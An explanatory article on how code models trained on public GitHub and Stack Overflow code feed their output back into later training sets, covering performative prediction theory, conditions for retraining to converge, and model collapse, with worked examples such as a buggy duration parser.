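# How code models reshape the public code they are trained on

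## How public code trains models, and how models write back into it

A code model is a language model that has been trained on code and can write it. Programmers use code models to finish a line, draft a function from a short description, or carry out a whole task such as fixing a bug. Most of the text these models are trained on is public. Much of it comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store, share and jointly edit software, and some comes from Stack Overflow, where they ask and answer technical questions.

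Programmers also publish much of what they write with the models, mostly on GitHub, where the developers of later models collect it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe a loop in which AI-written code enters repositories, the repositories enter the next training corpus, and the next model learns from its predecessors' output. Here, the corpus is all the public code and programming text from which developers draw their training sets. A round is one turn of the loop, in which somebody trains a model, deploys it, collects new data and trains the next one.

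### One function, once around

A programmer writing a small job scheduler in Python might type a function's name and a line describing it, and a code model would fill in the rest.

```python
import re

def parse_duration(text):
    """Convert a duration such as '1h30m' to seconds."""
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    return sum(int(n) * units[u]
               for n, u in re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text))
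```

The function correctly returns 5,400 seconds for "1h30m", the example in the description. But for "1.5h", the search pattern skips the "1." and matches "5h", so the function returns five hours. For "2 days" it returns zero. Neither case raises an error, so the flaw is easy to miss. The programmer tries the obvious input, gets the right number and accepts the suggestion.

The model could produce those lines because of its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. The text goes in as tokens, short pieces that are each a word or less. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project to bring code completion to the little-used language Pharo, follows the usual method and trains its models from left to right, so that each token is a guess from the ones before it. The measure of error is the next-token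 loss. At every position the model spreads probability over all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the loss is

loss = −ln p(the token that actually came next, given everything before it).

If "3600" is a single token and the model gave it probability 0.9 at that point in the function, the loss there is 0.11. At probability 0.1, it would be 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the whole training set. The loss doesn't measure whether the code works, so a pattern that misreads "1.5h" is as good a target as a correct one if it appears in the data. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on which code is included in the training set.

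The new function first has to get into the programmer's own project. In GitHub's glossary, a repository is in effect a project's folder, containing all its files and their revision histories. A commit records a change to one or more files, along with its author, its time and usually a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository, and the repository's collaborators can discuss, accept or reject it. The programmer commits the function and opens a pull request. An automatic build runs, the single test passes, a colleague glances at the code and approves it, and the function becomes part of the default branch, the main version of the project. Song and colleagues describe this process as a quality gate that has traditionally interrupted the loop, because a failed build blocks bad code no matter who or what wrote it. They also note that AI tools now produce code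 faster than people can review it, and that AI systems do a growing share of the reviewing. Here the gate worked as designed, but the flaw still got through because nobody had written a test for "1.5h".

A coding agent could have done all of this with less help. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it has completed a goal. The surrounding software sends the task to the model and checks the reply for tool calls, such as opening a file or running the tests. It carries them out, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the results to the model's input for the next pass. Some agents also commit the changes or open the pull request themselves. For researchers studying how models and public code shape each other, the main difference between agents and line-by-line completion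 is that an agent's work is easier to detect. An accepted completion leaves no explicit trace in the repository, while an agent often adds itself to the commit as a co-author, though users can turn this off in the settings.

Some months later a crawler, a program that downloads public files in bulk, reaches the repository. The largest open collection of source code is *The Stack v3*, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. Its list of repositories came from an archive of public GitHub events and from Software Heritage, a long-term archive of source code. According to the documentation, the crawler then fetched a single snapshot of each repository's default branch. It finished on 7 August 2025, the collection's cut-off date, with 224 million repositories. Similarly, a model's training cut-off is the date after which nothing enters its training data.

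The snapshot contains the files but not their history, so it omits any co-author line in a commit message. The data set does keep the identifier of the commit from which each snapshot came, so a patient researcher could look up the history on GitHub. But none of the fields that Hugging Face documents for each file records whether a language model wrote it, and the documentation lists GitHub users as the producers of the code.

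The first filter checks the licence, which sets out what others may do with the code. The Stack v3 excluded files under restrictive licences and kept those with a permissive licence or none. The programmer had put the permissive MIT licence at the top of the repository, so the function stays in. The Pharo project was stricter and took only MIT-licensed repositories, on the grounds that code without a licence falls under ordinary copyright.

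Public code is full of copies, so the next step removes near-duplicates. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the pipeline behind CodeParrot, a Python collection, discarded nearly 70% of its raw data, which gives an idea of how much repetition there is. For The Stack v3, the builders cut each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens. They then compared pairs of files by estimating the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in either. They grouped files that scored 0.7 or more and kept only the file from each group whose repository had the most stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a repository and show appreciation. They used forks, licence and age only to break ties, so the file they kept was not necessarily the original.

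Deduplication removes copied files, but it mostly can't remove repeated model suggestions, because it compares whole files. If a thousand programmers accept `parse_duration` into a thousand different programs, two of those files might each have 400 distinct sequences and share only the 40 that belong to the function. Their similarity is then 40 divided by 760, or about 0.05, so deduplication keeps both.

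The code then goes through quality filters, which for The Stack v3 are simple rules. They drop files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters, files with very long lines, and files whose first five lines carry a marker of automatic generation. Conventional code generators print such markers, but completion tools don't. No step runs the code. The function passes the filters and enters a training set of about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, with its treatment of "1.5h" intact.

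Other developers' filters would have been harder to pass. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled only repositories with at least ten stars, which a new job scheduler is unlikely to have. *Seed-Coder* (2025) cut its raw GitHub data by about 98% in preprocessing alone, then used a model to score the remaining files on qualities such as clarity and modularity. A short, tidy, documented function would probably score well regardless of how it handles decimals. This is a guess, but the concern is reasonable because a filter for readable code selects for something that language models are good at producing.

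Finally, someone trains a new model on the result. One file among billions makes no measurable difference to the model, but a thousand files with the same search pattern might make it slightly more likely to give the same suggestion to the next programmer who types `def parse_duration`. The three versions of The Stack have cut-offs in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so code written with this year's models may not reach an open training set for a year or more.

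Stack Overflow supplies explanations of code, whereas a repository file usually shows finished code without the reasons for it. The survey lists Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, alongside GitHub as a source of The Pile, an early and widely used 825-gigabyte training collection. People asking questions on Stack Overflow describe in ordinary language what they wanted, often including the code that failed and the error message. Others explain the cause and give a fix, and readers vote on whether the answer helped. If someone had asked there why a parser turns "1.5h" into five hours, the answer would have connected the wrong result to the search pattern, which nothing in the scheduler's repository does.

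### A prediction that changes what it predicts

This situation is known as performative prediction. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021, *Performative Prediction*). A traffic service that forecasts an empty road makes its own forecast wrong, because it sends drivers onto the road and the road fills up. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

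Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the forecast's effect and publish one that still comes true. Machine learning mostly continued to assume that the data don't change. When they do, they appear to the developer to drift, and the standard remedy is to retrain on newer data, which the current model has already influenced.

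A code model's suggestion is almost literally a self-fulfilling prediction. It predicts what comes next in the file, and when the programmer accepts it, the prediction comes true because the model made it. Without the suggestion, the same programmer might have written a stricter parser that rejects "1.5h" with an error message, but that version does not appear in the corpus. Programmers also reject and edit suggestions, and a user who loses three and a half hours to a misread duration will file a bug report. These corrections move the data back towards code that works, though how far is an empirical question.

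This loop can arise without anyone intending it, unlike training on synthetic data, where a developer generates code for the purpose and knows which part of the training set is synthetic. It also differs from benchmark contamination, in which test material overlaps with the training data. *UltraData-Code* (2026) notes that this overlap makes the evaluation unreliable.

### Three ways to change the corpus

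The most obvious way models change public code is by adding to it. Researchers can count these additions, at least where agents leave their names. EconoTimes (2026) reported GitHub figures showing that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 (*More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*). This figure may overstate how much agent code reaches the training corpus, because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, which public crawlers cannot access, and collaborators may reject a pull request. Counts based on visible traces are too low because they miss ordinary completions and every agent whose user has disabled the co-author line.

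Models can also change how people write. A programmer who has accepted the same search pattern several times may start typing it unaided, and any count of authorship would class that code as human-written. People have also begun to write for agents. Robbes and colleagues describe guidance files, in which developers explain a project's structure, commands and conventions to agents, and which they usually commit to the repository. Evidence that models change how people write has to come from the text itself, either from changes in naming, structure or choice of library over time, or from differences between people who use the tools and people who don't. This evidence is harder to interpret than a count of authorship, because programming style was changing before code models existed and would have kept changing without them.

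The remaining effect is that some questions and answers are never posted. The programmer with the misread duration asks a chatbot, gets a repair in seconds, and never posts the question on Stack Overflow, so nobody answers it there and no later model can learn from the exchange. Crawling and filtering cannot recover an answer that was never posted. To estimate how many are missing, researchers have to compare activity on the site with what they think it would have been without the models, and the estimate is only as reliable as that comparison. Counting agent-written pull requests doesn't help with this estimate, and a fall in the number of questions doesn't show how people now write their code.

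## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

If developers repeat this loop many times, the models may settle into a final state or keep changing. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which they settle, which depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Much of the work published in 2026 concerns what happens when that response is too strong to meet the condition.

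### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be everything that training adjusts in a model, which for a code model is its billions of weights. The distribution map D takes a deployed model θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that exist after its deployment. For a code model, D(θ) is the distribution of public code after programmers have worked with the model for a round. A draw z from D(θ) is one piece of that code, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it, for instance the next-token loss.

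The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, because a change in the model alters both the predictions and the text there is to predict. In ordinary retraining the developer ignores the effect on the text and fits a new model to the latest data as if they were fixed. If G(θ) is the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ), repeated retraining is the rule

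θ(next) = G(θ).

A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining on the data it caused returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes, but that confirming optimality would require knowing how every other possible model would have performed on the data it would have caused.

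### Why weak feedback dies out

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models are r apart, the data distributions they produce are at most ε·r apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards, so the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex and has a single lowest point.

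The theorem combines them into one ratio, ρ = εβ/γ. For any two deployed models θ and θ′,

distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ ρ · distance between θ and θ′.

If ρ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the distance falls to a hundredth of its original size within seven rounds. At ρ = 0.9 this can take 44 rounds.

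The proof traces the effect of a change in the model through one pass of the loop. If θ and θ′ are a distance r apart, then by the definition of sensitivity, the data they lead to differ by at most ε·r.

The model G(θ′) minimizes the average loss on the data from θ′, so the slope of that loss is zero at G(θ′). The data from θ are at most ε·r away from the data from θ′, so by smoothness the average loss on the data from θ has a slope of at most β·ε·r at G(θ′).

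Because of the curvature, a model at distance s from G(θ), the best fit to the data from θ, has a slope of at least γ·s on that data. Since the slope at G(θ′) is at most βε·r, the distance between G(θ′) and G(θ) is at most (εβ/γ)·r. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a map that always shrinks distances by a fixed factor has one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to it.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without curvature, it can fail however weak the feedback is. In their example, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is β·y·θ, which is a straight line in θ. If the developer deploys θ = 0.3, the outcome is slightly positive, so the lowest loss on the new data is at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes the outcome negative, so the best fit becomes θ = 1, and the models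 keep alternating between −1 and 1. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it, because any nonzero outcome, however small, puts the best fit at one end of the range.

If the data respond to the deployed model in jumps, there may be no stable model to reach. Suppose the model predicts a single number, the outcome is 1 when that number is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

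### Function length, round by round

An invented example shows what the theorem means for code. Suppose a model writes functions with a mean length of m lines. Programmers use it for a round, and the mean length in the new public code becomes

m′ = 10 + b·m.

The 10 comes from the programmers' habits and doesn't depend on the model. The feedback strength b is how much of the model's tendency reappears in the data. The next model learns the new mean and writes functions of that length. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is b, so ρ is also b (for positive b).

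With b = 0.5, a starting length of 30 lines becomes 25, 22.5 and then 21.25, and the gap to 20 halves each time. With b = 1.1, the same starting length becomes 43, 57.3 and then 73.0, and it grows without limit. b could exceed 1 if programmers accept the model's draft and then add error handling and logging in proportion to its length. The equation m = 10 + 1.1·m has a solution at −100 lines, but a length can't be negative, and retraining moves away from that value.

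Even a loop that settles can leave the code very different from what people would have written without it. Functions in this example would have 10 lines without feedback, but they end up with 20 when b = 0.5 and 100 when b = 0.9. In general, the loop multiplies the programmers' own contribution by 1/(1 − b).

### A stable signal under strong feedback

The same equation, with whole prediction functions in place of single numbers, is the basis of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that after a predictor h goes out, the average outcome in a context X is

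a·f\*(X) + b·h(X).

Here f\* is the stable signal, a component of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and a is its strength. Hardt gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The video's quality is the stable signal. A high prediction also raises watch time, because the platform then shows the video more prominently.

Without any correction, retraining on squared error converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes

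f(next) = (a·f\* + b·f) / (1 + δ).

The penalty divides the feedback by 1 + δ, so for positive b, retraining converges if δ is greater than b − 1. In the function-length example with b = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 0.5 changes the sequence from 30, 43, 57.3 to 30, 28.7, 27.7, which approaches 25.

But the 25-line limit depends on the penalty. With δ = 1 it would be 11.1. The model also no longer matches its data, because the penalty holds its functions at 25 lines while those in the public code average 37.5. Regularization does preserve proportions. If programmers alone would contribute 10 lines to one kind of function and 20 to another, the model settles at 25 and 50, or at 11.1 and 22.2 with δ = 1, so the longer kind stays twice as long. Hardt describes this as convergence to the direction of the stable signal, and it suits applications that only need a ranking.

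For such applications Hardt also proposes normalization, in which the developer rescales the predictor to a fixed size after each training run. This stops feedback from inflating the predictions, and the stable signal pulls them slightly towards its direction in every round. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictor and the stable signal by at most b/(a + b). If 90% of a click comes from the display ranking (b) and 10% from the quality of the item (a), the factor is 0.9. The predictor converges to quality, but cutting the initial error a hundredfold may take 44 rounds.

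This result holds only if the feedback is equally strong in every context. Hardt also works out the case where b varies with the context, and the proportions are then no longer preserved. Suppose programmers contribute 12 lines of their own to parsers, with b = 0.5, and 10 lines to test functions, with b = 0.8. Unpenalized retraining settles at 24 lines for parsers and 50 for test functions, which reverses their order. Varying feedback seems more realistic for code, since programmers probably adopt more of a model's routine code than of its unusual code.

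### Measuring the feedback from three models

Hardt shows that a developer can work out b from three consecutive models, without waiting for the loop to settle. Subtracting one round's equation from the next removes the constant, so without a penalty each change is b times the change before it. In the example, the length falls by 5 lines from 30 to 25, then by 2.5, so b = 2.5/5 = 0.5. The programmers' contribution is then 25 − 0.5·30 = 10, and the stable length is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The method also works for a diverging loop, where successive changes of 13 and 14.3 give b = 14.3/13 = 1.1.

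Programming habits also change for reasons other than feedback. Suppose the programmers' own contribution rises from 10 lines to 11 between the two rounds, perhaps because a popular framework requires more setup. The lengths are now 30, 25 and 23.5, and the ratio is 1.5/5, or 0.3. The developer would conclude that feedback is much weaker than it is. Hardt's equations for the drifting case have extra terms for these outside changes, but one sequence of models doesn't contain enough information to separate them from feedback. The developer would need other evidence, such as code from programmers who didn't use the model.

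Outside influences can still help retraining settle. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data in which a share α comes from a source the model doesn't affect. The contraction factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ, so a loop that would otherwise diverge can converge. In the function-length example with b = 1.1, suppose a tenth of the new code comes from people who ignore the model and write 10-line functions. The update becomes m′ = 10 + 0.99·m, which converges to 1,000 lines. If half the code came from such people, the limit would be about 22 lines.

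If the outside source changes, the stable model moves and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss by the model's initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. With b = 0.5 and a human contribution that grows by one line per round, the stable length rises by two lines per round, and the model ends up permanently four lines behind. That error would be tolerable, but rapid and unpredictable changes in the outside source would cause larger errors.

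### When one stable model is hard to find

Hardt's equations are easy to solve because the feedback is affine (a constant plus a linear term) and nothing limits the size of the predictions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the affine response and the squared loss but restricts the model's parameters to a bounded set, such as a cube. Some parameters may then sit at the edge of the cube and others inside it, and the algorithm has to find a consistent combination.

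Finding a stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows an efficient way to find it in general. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Efficient algorithms still exist when ρ is even closer to 1, within a margin that depends on the accuracy wanted, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

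A developer can always increase the regularization penalty until ρ drops below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the equilibria worth finding. The 25-line model above is a mild example, since it is stable for the penalized loss but doesn't fit its own data. However, PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. The proof uses deliberately awkward distribution maps, and there is no evidence that programmers respond to code models in that way.

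A developer can get around this difficulty by deploying a mixture of models and drawing one at random for each request. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that results from deploying the mixture. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that developers can obtain a stable mixture from any no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm updates the model round by round so that its average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture gives equal weight to every model deployed during those rounds.

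In the example with jumps, retraining on the latest round alone produced 1, 0, 1, 0. If the developer instead retrains on all the data so far, the prediction is the average of the past outcomes, which approaches one half. Roughly half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and for such data no fixed prediction has a lower squared error than one half. The mixture of these models is therefore nearly stable, although no individual model is.

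The guarantee holds however the data respond to the model, but the loss has to be convex, or bowl-shaped. Farina and Perdomo's companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), gives a non-convex loss, with values from 0 to 1, for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25.

The companion paper also bounds the number of deployments needed, since putting a new model into service often costs more than collecting data. For a model with d parameters, reaching a stable mixture of accuracy ε′ takes about d·log(1/ε′) deployments, and no method can do much better in the worst case when ε′ is below about 1/d. If ρ is at most 1, the developer can then average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

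The formula gives a modest number of deployments for a small model, but 4.6 billion for a code model with a billion parameters and an accuracy of 0.01. The older approach, which uses no-regret algorithms, doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the same way. With gradient descent and conveniently scaled constants, it would take about 22,500 deployments, each a tiny update. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen deployments a year.

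### Old code and several developers

The discussion so far has assumed that each round's data depend only on the latest model. But public code accumulates, so a crawler that visits GitHub after this year's model comes out also collects functions written with earlier models and functions that predate them all. Researchers call this setting stateful. Farina and Perdomo describe a simple version, due to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in which each round replaces a fixed fraction of the old distribution with the response to the current model.

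Suppose a tenth of the corpus turns over each round in the function-length example. With b = 0.5, the mean length falls from 30 to 29.5 and then to about 29.0. It still approaches 20, but the gap shrinks by only 5% a round. With b = 1.1, the mean rises from 30 to 31.3 and then to 32.6, and it takes about ten rounds to reach 43 lines, which took one round when the whole corpus was replaced. Old code therefore slows the loop but doesn't change whether the mean settles or at what value. With b = 1.1 the mean still grows without limit, though a developer who saw functions lengthen by about a line per round might reasonably think the loop was harmless.

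Old code also distorts the estimate of b from three models. In the slow, convergent case, successive changes have a ratio of 0.95, although b is 0.5. The estimated stable length is still correct, at 20, because slower turnover reduces the apparent human contribution by the same factor as it reduces the ratio's distance from 1.

Farina and Perdomo prove a weaker guarantee for data that can depend on past models in any way. A no-regret algorithm yields a sequence of models whose average loss is close to that of the best fixed model on the same data. This doesn't imply that the models or the data ever stop changing.

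Several companies train on the same public code, and each model affects the data for all of them. For this setting, Farina and Perdomo cite a condition by Narang and colleagues, under which retraining converges if the squares of the developers' individual εβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. Farina and Perdomo remark that this becomes harder to satisfy as the number of developers grows. That is true if each new developer adds influence of its own. If the developers instead divide a fixed number of programmers equally, each model's influence shrinks as others enter. In the function-length example, the new mean would then be 10 + b times the average of all the models' lengths, and the condition reduces to b below 1, the same as for a single developer.

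In that simple case, the developers' models also become identical after one round because they all fit the same corpus. Real developers filter their data differently and add private data, which would preserve some differences between their models. Competition between models is therefore unlikely to weaken the loop unless developers use different data or train for different goals.

### How well the theory fits code models

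The theorem doesn't apply directly to a code model, because the next-token loss of a neural network isn't convex in the weights. Swapping two internal units of a network, along with their connections, gives different weights that make identical predictions. The predictions are usually worse halfway between the two settings, so the loss has several separate low points, and a single number γ can't describe its shape.

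Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this by measuring distances between predictions rather than between weights. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the weights. They prove that retraining converges to a classifier with unique predictions, or to a small neighbourhood of one when the set of functions the network can represent isn't convex.

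In return, they need a stricter condition on the data. They measure shifts by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to data that could never appear under another. This condition is hard to satisfy for code, where a model may introduce a function name that nobody had used before. Their proof also needs a loss with a bounded slope. The slope of −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a developer would have to keep the predicted probabilities away from zero.

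Hardt's approach also works with predictions, including those trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use for next-token prediction. If the model's raw scores for each option feed back in an affine way, retraining on this loss follows the same equation as before. Hardt also applies the idea to language models that learn from both real and generated text. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in each round. Developers also train code models for goals other than matching the corpus, such as passing tests, and the equation does not cover that training.

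A larger gap is that nobody seems to have published an estimate of ε or b for a code model. Sensitivity is particularly hard to measure because it is a worst case over all pairs of models and requires a distance between whole bodies of code. Measuring feedback strength for one feature, such as function length or the use of a certain library, is more realistic, but researchers would still have to separate feedback from drift and from the slow turnover of old code. Until somebody does this, we can't use the theory to determine whether the loop around public code converges.

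The small number of rounds also matters. The Stack, for example, has had three versions since 2022. After three rounds with b = 0.5, an eighth of the original gap remains. With b = 0.9, 73% remains, and with b = 1.1 the lengths in the example grow from 30 to 73. The limits in these theorems assume that nothing else changes, which is implausible over dozens of model generations. For code, the size and direction of the next few steps are more useful than the eventual limit.

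### Stable does not mean good

Retraining can settle on a model that is wrong, because stability means only that the model's predictions match the data they helped to produce. Suppose every duration parser in public code misread "1.5h" as five hours, and the model suggested the same parser. Programmers would accept it, the next corpus would contain the same mistake, and retraining would produce the same model.

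If the feedback is weak, a stable model comes close to the lowest achievable performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly with the data, stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε. But if the feedback is strong, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, as in examples from earlier work that Farina and Perdomo cite.

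The optimal model is not necessarily a better goal for developers, because its risk is low on data that it helped to shape, and a model can lower its risk by making the data easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example translates readily into code. Suppose there are two ways to write a loop. Without a model's influence, programmers choose style A 60% of the time in one kind of project and style B 60% of the time in another. The model predicts how likely each style is, and its prediction shifts the programmers' choice by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%.

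The stable model predicts the favoured style with probability 62.5%, and programmers then use it 62.5% of the time. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but programmers then use the style only 63.3% of the time. Despite this overconfidence, its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 against 0.2344. The exaggerated prediction pushes programmers further towards the favoured style, which makes their choices easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss in accuracy. In the function-length example, the stable and optimal models are the same because the model changes the mean length but not the spread.

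With next-token loss and enough influence, the same incentive would favour uniform code. If every public file were the same, a model could predict all of it almost perfectly, and the performative risk would be close to zero. A developer who simply retrains doesn't aim for this, because they treat the data as given. In the methods for performative optimality that Lee and Zrnic analyse, the developer instead deploys slightly altered models, observes how the data change, and moves towards lower risk. If these methods were applied to code with next-token loss as the only target, they would reward a model for making programmers more predictable, whether or not their programs worked.

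## Training on a mixture of human and generated code

In the function-length example, programmers added ten lines of their own to whatever the model contributed. A training set can also be a mixture of code that people wrote without a model and code that the previous model wrote. The strength of the feedback is then λ, the generated share of the training set. Hardt solves this case for language models, assuming that each model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly.

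### What copying does to a gap

Take one context, such as the first half of a duration parser. Let P\* be the probabilities of the possible next tokens in fresh human code, meaning new code that people write without a model, and let P be the current model's probabilities. In the next training set, the probabilities are

Q = (1 − λ)·P\* + λ·P.

The average next-token loss is lowest for a model that gives every token the probability it has in the data. So the next model is simply Q, and subtracting P\* from both sides gives

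P(next) − P\* = λ·(P − P\*).

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and human code by λ. Suppose people use a certain search pattern in 20% of their parsers and the first model uses it in 50%. With λ = 0.4, the model's rate falls to 32%, then 24.8%, then 21.9%, and after five rounds about 1% of the original gap is left. With λ = 0.9, about 59% of the gap is left after five rounds, and the model still uses the pattern in about 38% of parsers.

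The calculation applies to each context separately, so the result holds even if models change how often a context comes up, as long as every context keeps occurring. Models might, for instance, make people write more tests.

If the generated share varies, the remaining gap is the original gap times the product of all the λs so far. That product tends to zero exactly when the fresh shares, 1 − λ, add up to infinity, or when some round contains no generated code. Fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the condition, leaving a tenth of the gap after nine rounds and continuing to close it. Fresh shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and half of the gap never closes. So the human share can shrink towards zero without preventing convergence, provided it shrinks slowly enough. With no fresh code, the model gets neither better nor worse, because with unlimited data it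 reproduces its own output distribution exactly.

### A pool that keeps everything

Developers rarely throw old data away, so Hardt also considers a pool to which each round adds r units of fresh human code and g units of generated code. The current model matches the whole pool, so adding its output leaves the pool's proportions as they were. Only the fresh units move them, and each round multiplies the gap by

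1 − r / (size of the enlarged pool).

As the pool grows, r becomes a smaller share of it, so each round closes less of the gap. After t rounds, the gap is roughly proportional to t^(−r/(r+g)), a slower decline than if it shrank by a fixed factor each round.

If the developer trains on the whole pool, and the pool starts with as much code as each round adds, 0.38 of the gap is left after five rounds when 40% of the new code is generated, and 0.86 when 90% is. If the developer trains only on the latest round, 0.01 and 0.59 are left. With the whole pool, each further halving of the gap multiplies the total number of rounds by about three at 40% generated code and by about a thousand at 90%.

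These formulas give a reason to discard old code only if a gap already exists. If the original pool consists of human code and the first model fits it perfectly, there is no gap to close, and keeping the old code protects the corpus. But keeping it also slows the corpus's adaptation when people change how they write, which Hardt's mixture formulas leave out by treating P\* as fixed. Suppose a new release of a library replaces one call with another, and the pool already holds 100 units of code. If people write all ten of the next units by hand, with the new call, the pool moves 9% of the way to the new practice. If models trained on the old pool write nine of those units, it moves 0.9% of the way.

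### When every model adds a little

A real model may not copy its data exactly. It might write slightly more comments than the code it learned from, for example because its developer later trained it on tidy, well-explained solutions. The following extension of the mixture isn't in Hardt's paper.

Let d be the distance between the training set and fresh human code on one trait, such as comment lines per 100 lines of code. A model trained on that set writes code at distance d + c, where c is the shift that each model adds. The next training set is then at distance

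d(next) = λ·(d + c),

and the loop settles where d no longer changes, at

d = λc / (1 − λ).

When generated code makes up 40% of the training set (λ = 0.4), the offset settles at 0.67c, which is less than the shift c that a single model adds. At λ = 0.9 it settles at 9c. If each model adds two comment lines per 100, the training set ends up with 1.3 extra comment lines per 100 at λ = 0.4 and 18 at λ = 0.9. If the pool accumulates code across rounds, the offset approaches the same value more slowly. Early measurements at λ = 0.9 would understate the eventual offset, since it reaches only 2.4c after three rounds.

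While a fixed part of each training set remains fresh human code, neither copying alone nor copying with a constant shift can make a trait diverge. Divergence requires amplification, meaning that the model exaggerates the deviations it finds. If λ is the generated share of the training set and the model turns a deviation d into k·d + c, each round multiplies the deviation by λk, and it grows without limit when λk is above 1. This requires k to be above 2.5 when λ = 0.4, but a k of 1.12 is enough when λ = 0.9. Amplification could come from the way programs sample from a model, or from programmers adopting a library because models keep suggesting it.

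Work on image generators supports the idea of a stable offset. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and mixes fresh samples into every round of training. In each round, the sampler stops slightly too early, and this error alone makes the models drift away from the real data despite the fresh samples. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to track how errors build up over rounds.

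A training loop can also converge on useless output. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained diffusion models from scratch on images generated by their predecessors, with no fresh data. When the models received class labels, the images changed quickly at first and then hardly at all from one generation to the next. Handwritten digits remained legible but turned into repeated templates. On five classes of photographs, most recognizable objects disappeared within five rounds, leaving textures and blobs of colour.

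### How rare patterns disappear

With unlimited data, a rare pattern survives any number of copies. With a finite sample, it can be missing by chance. If one function in 10,000 uses some unusual but correct way of parsing a duration, the probability that none of 5,000 sampled functions uses it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the pattern. If the next model is trained only on this model's output, the pattern is permanently lost. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a chain eventually produces only one pattern, even if every model reproduces its sample perfectly. The chance that a given pattern is the survivor equals its original frequency, so this one has a 99.99% chance of eventually vanishing.

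A pattern that the model no longer produces can return through fresh human code. If the next sample again has 5,000 functions, 3,000 of them are fresh at λ = 0.4, and the pattern returns with probability 0.26. At λ = 0.9, only 500 are fresh, and the probability is 0.05.

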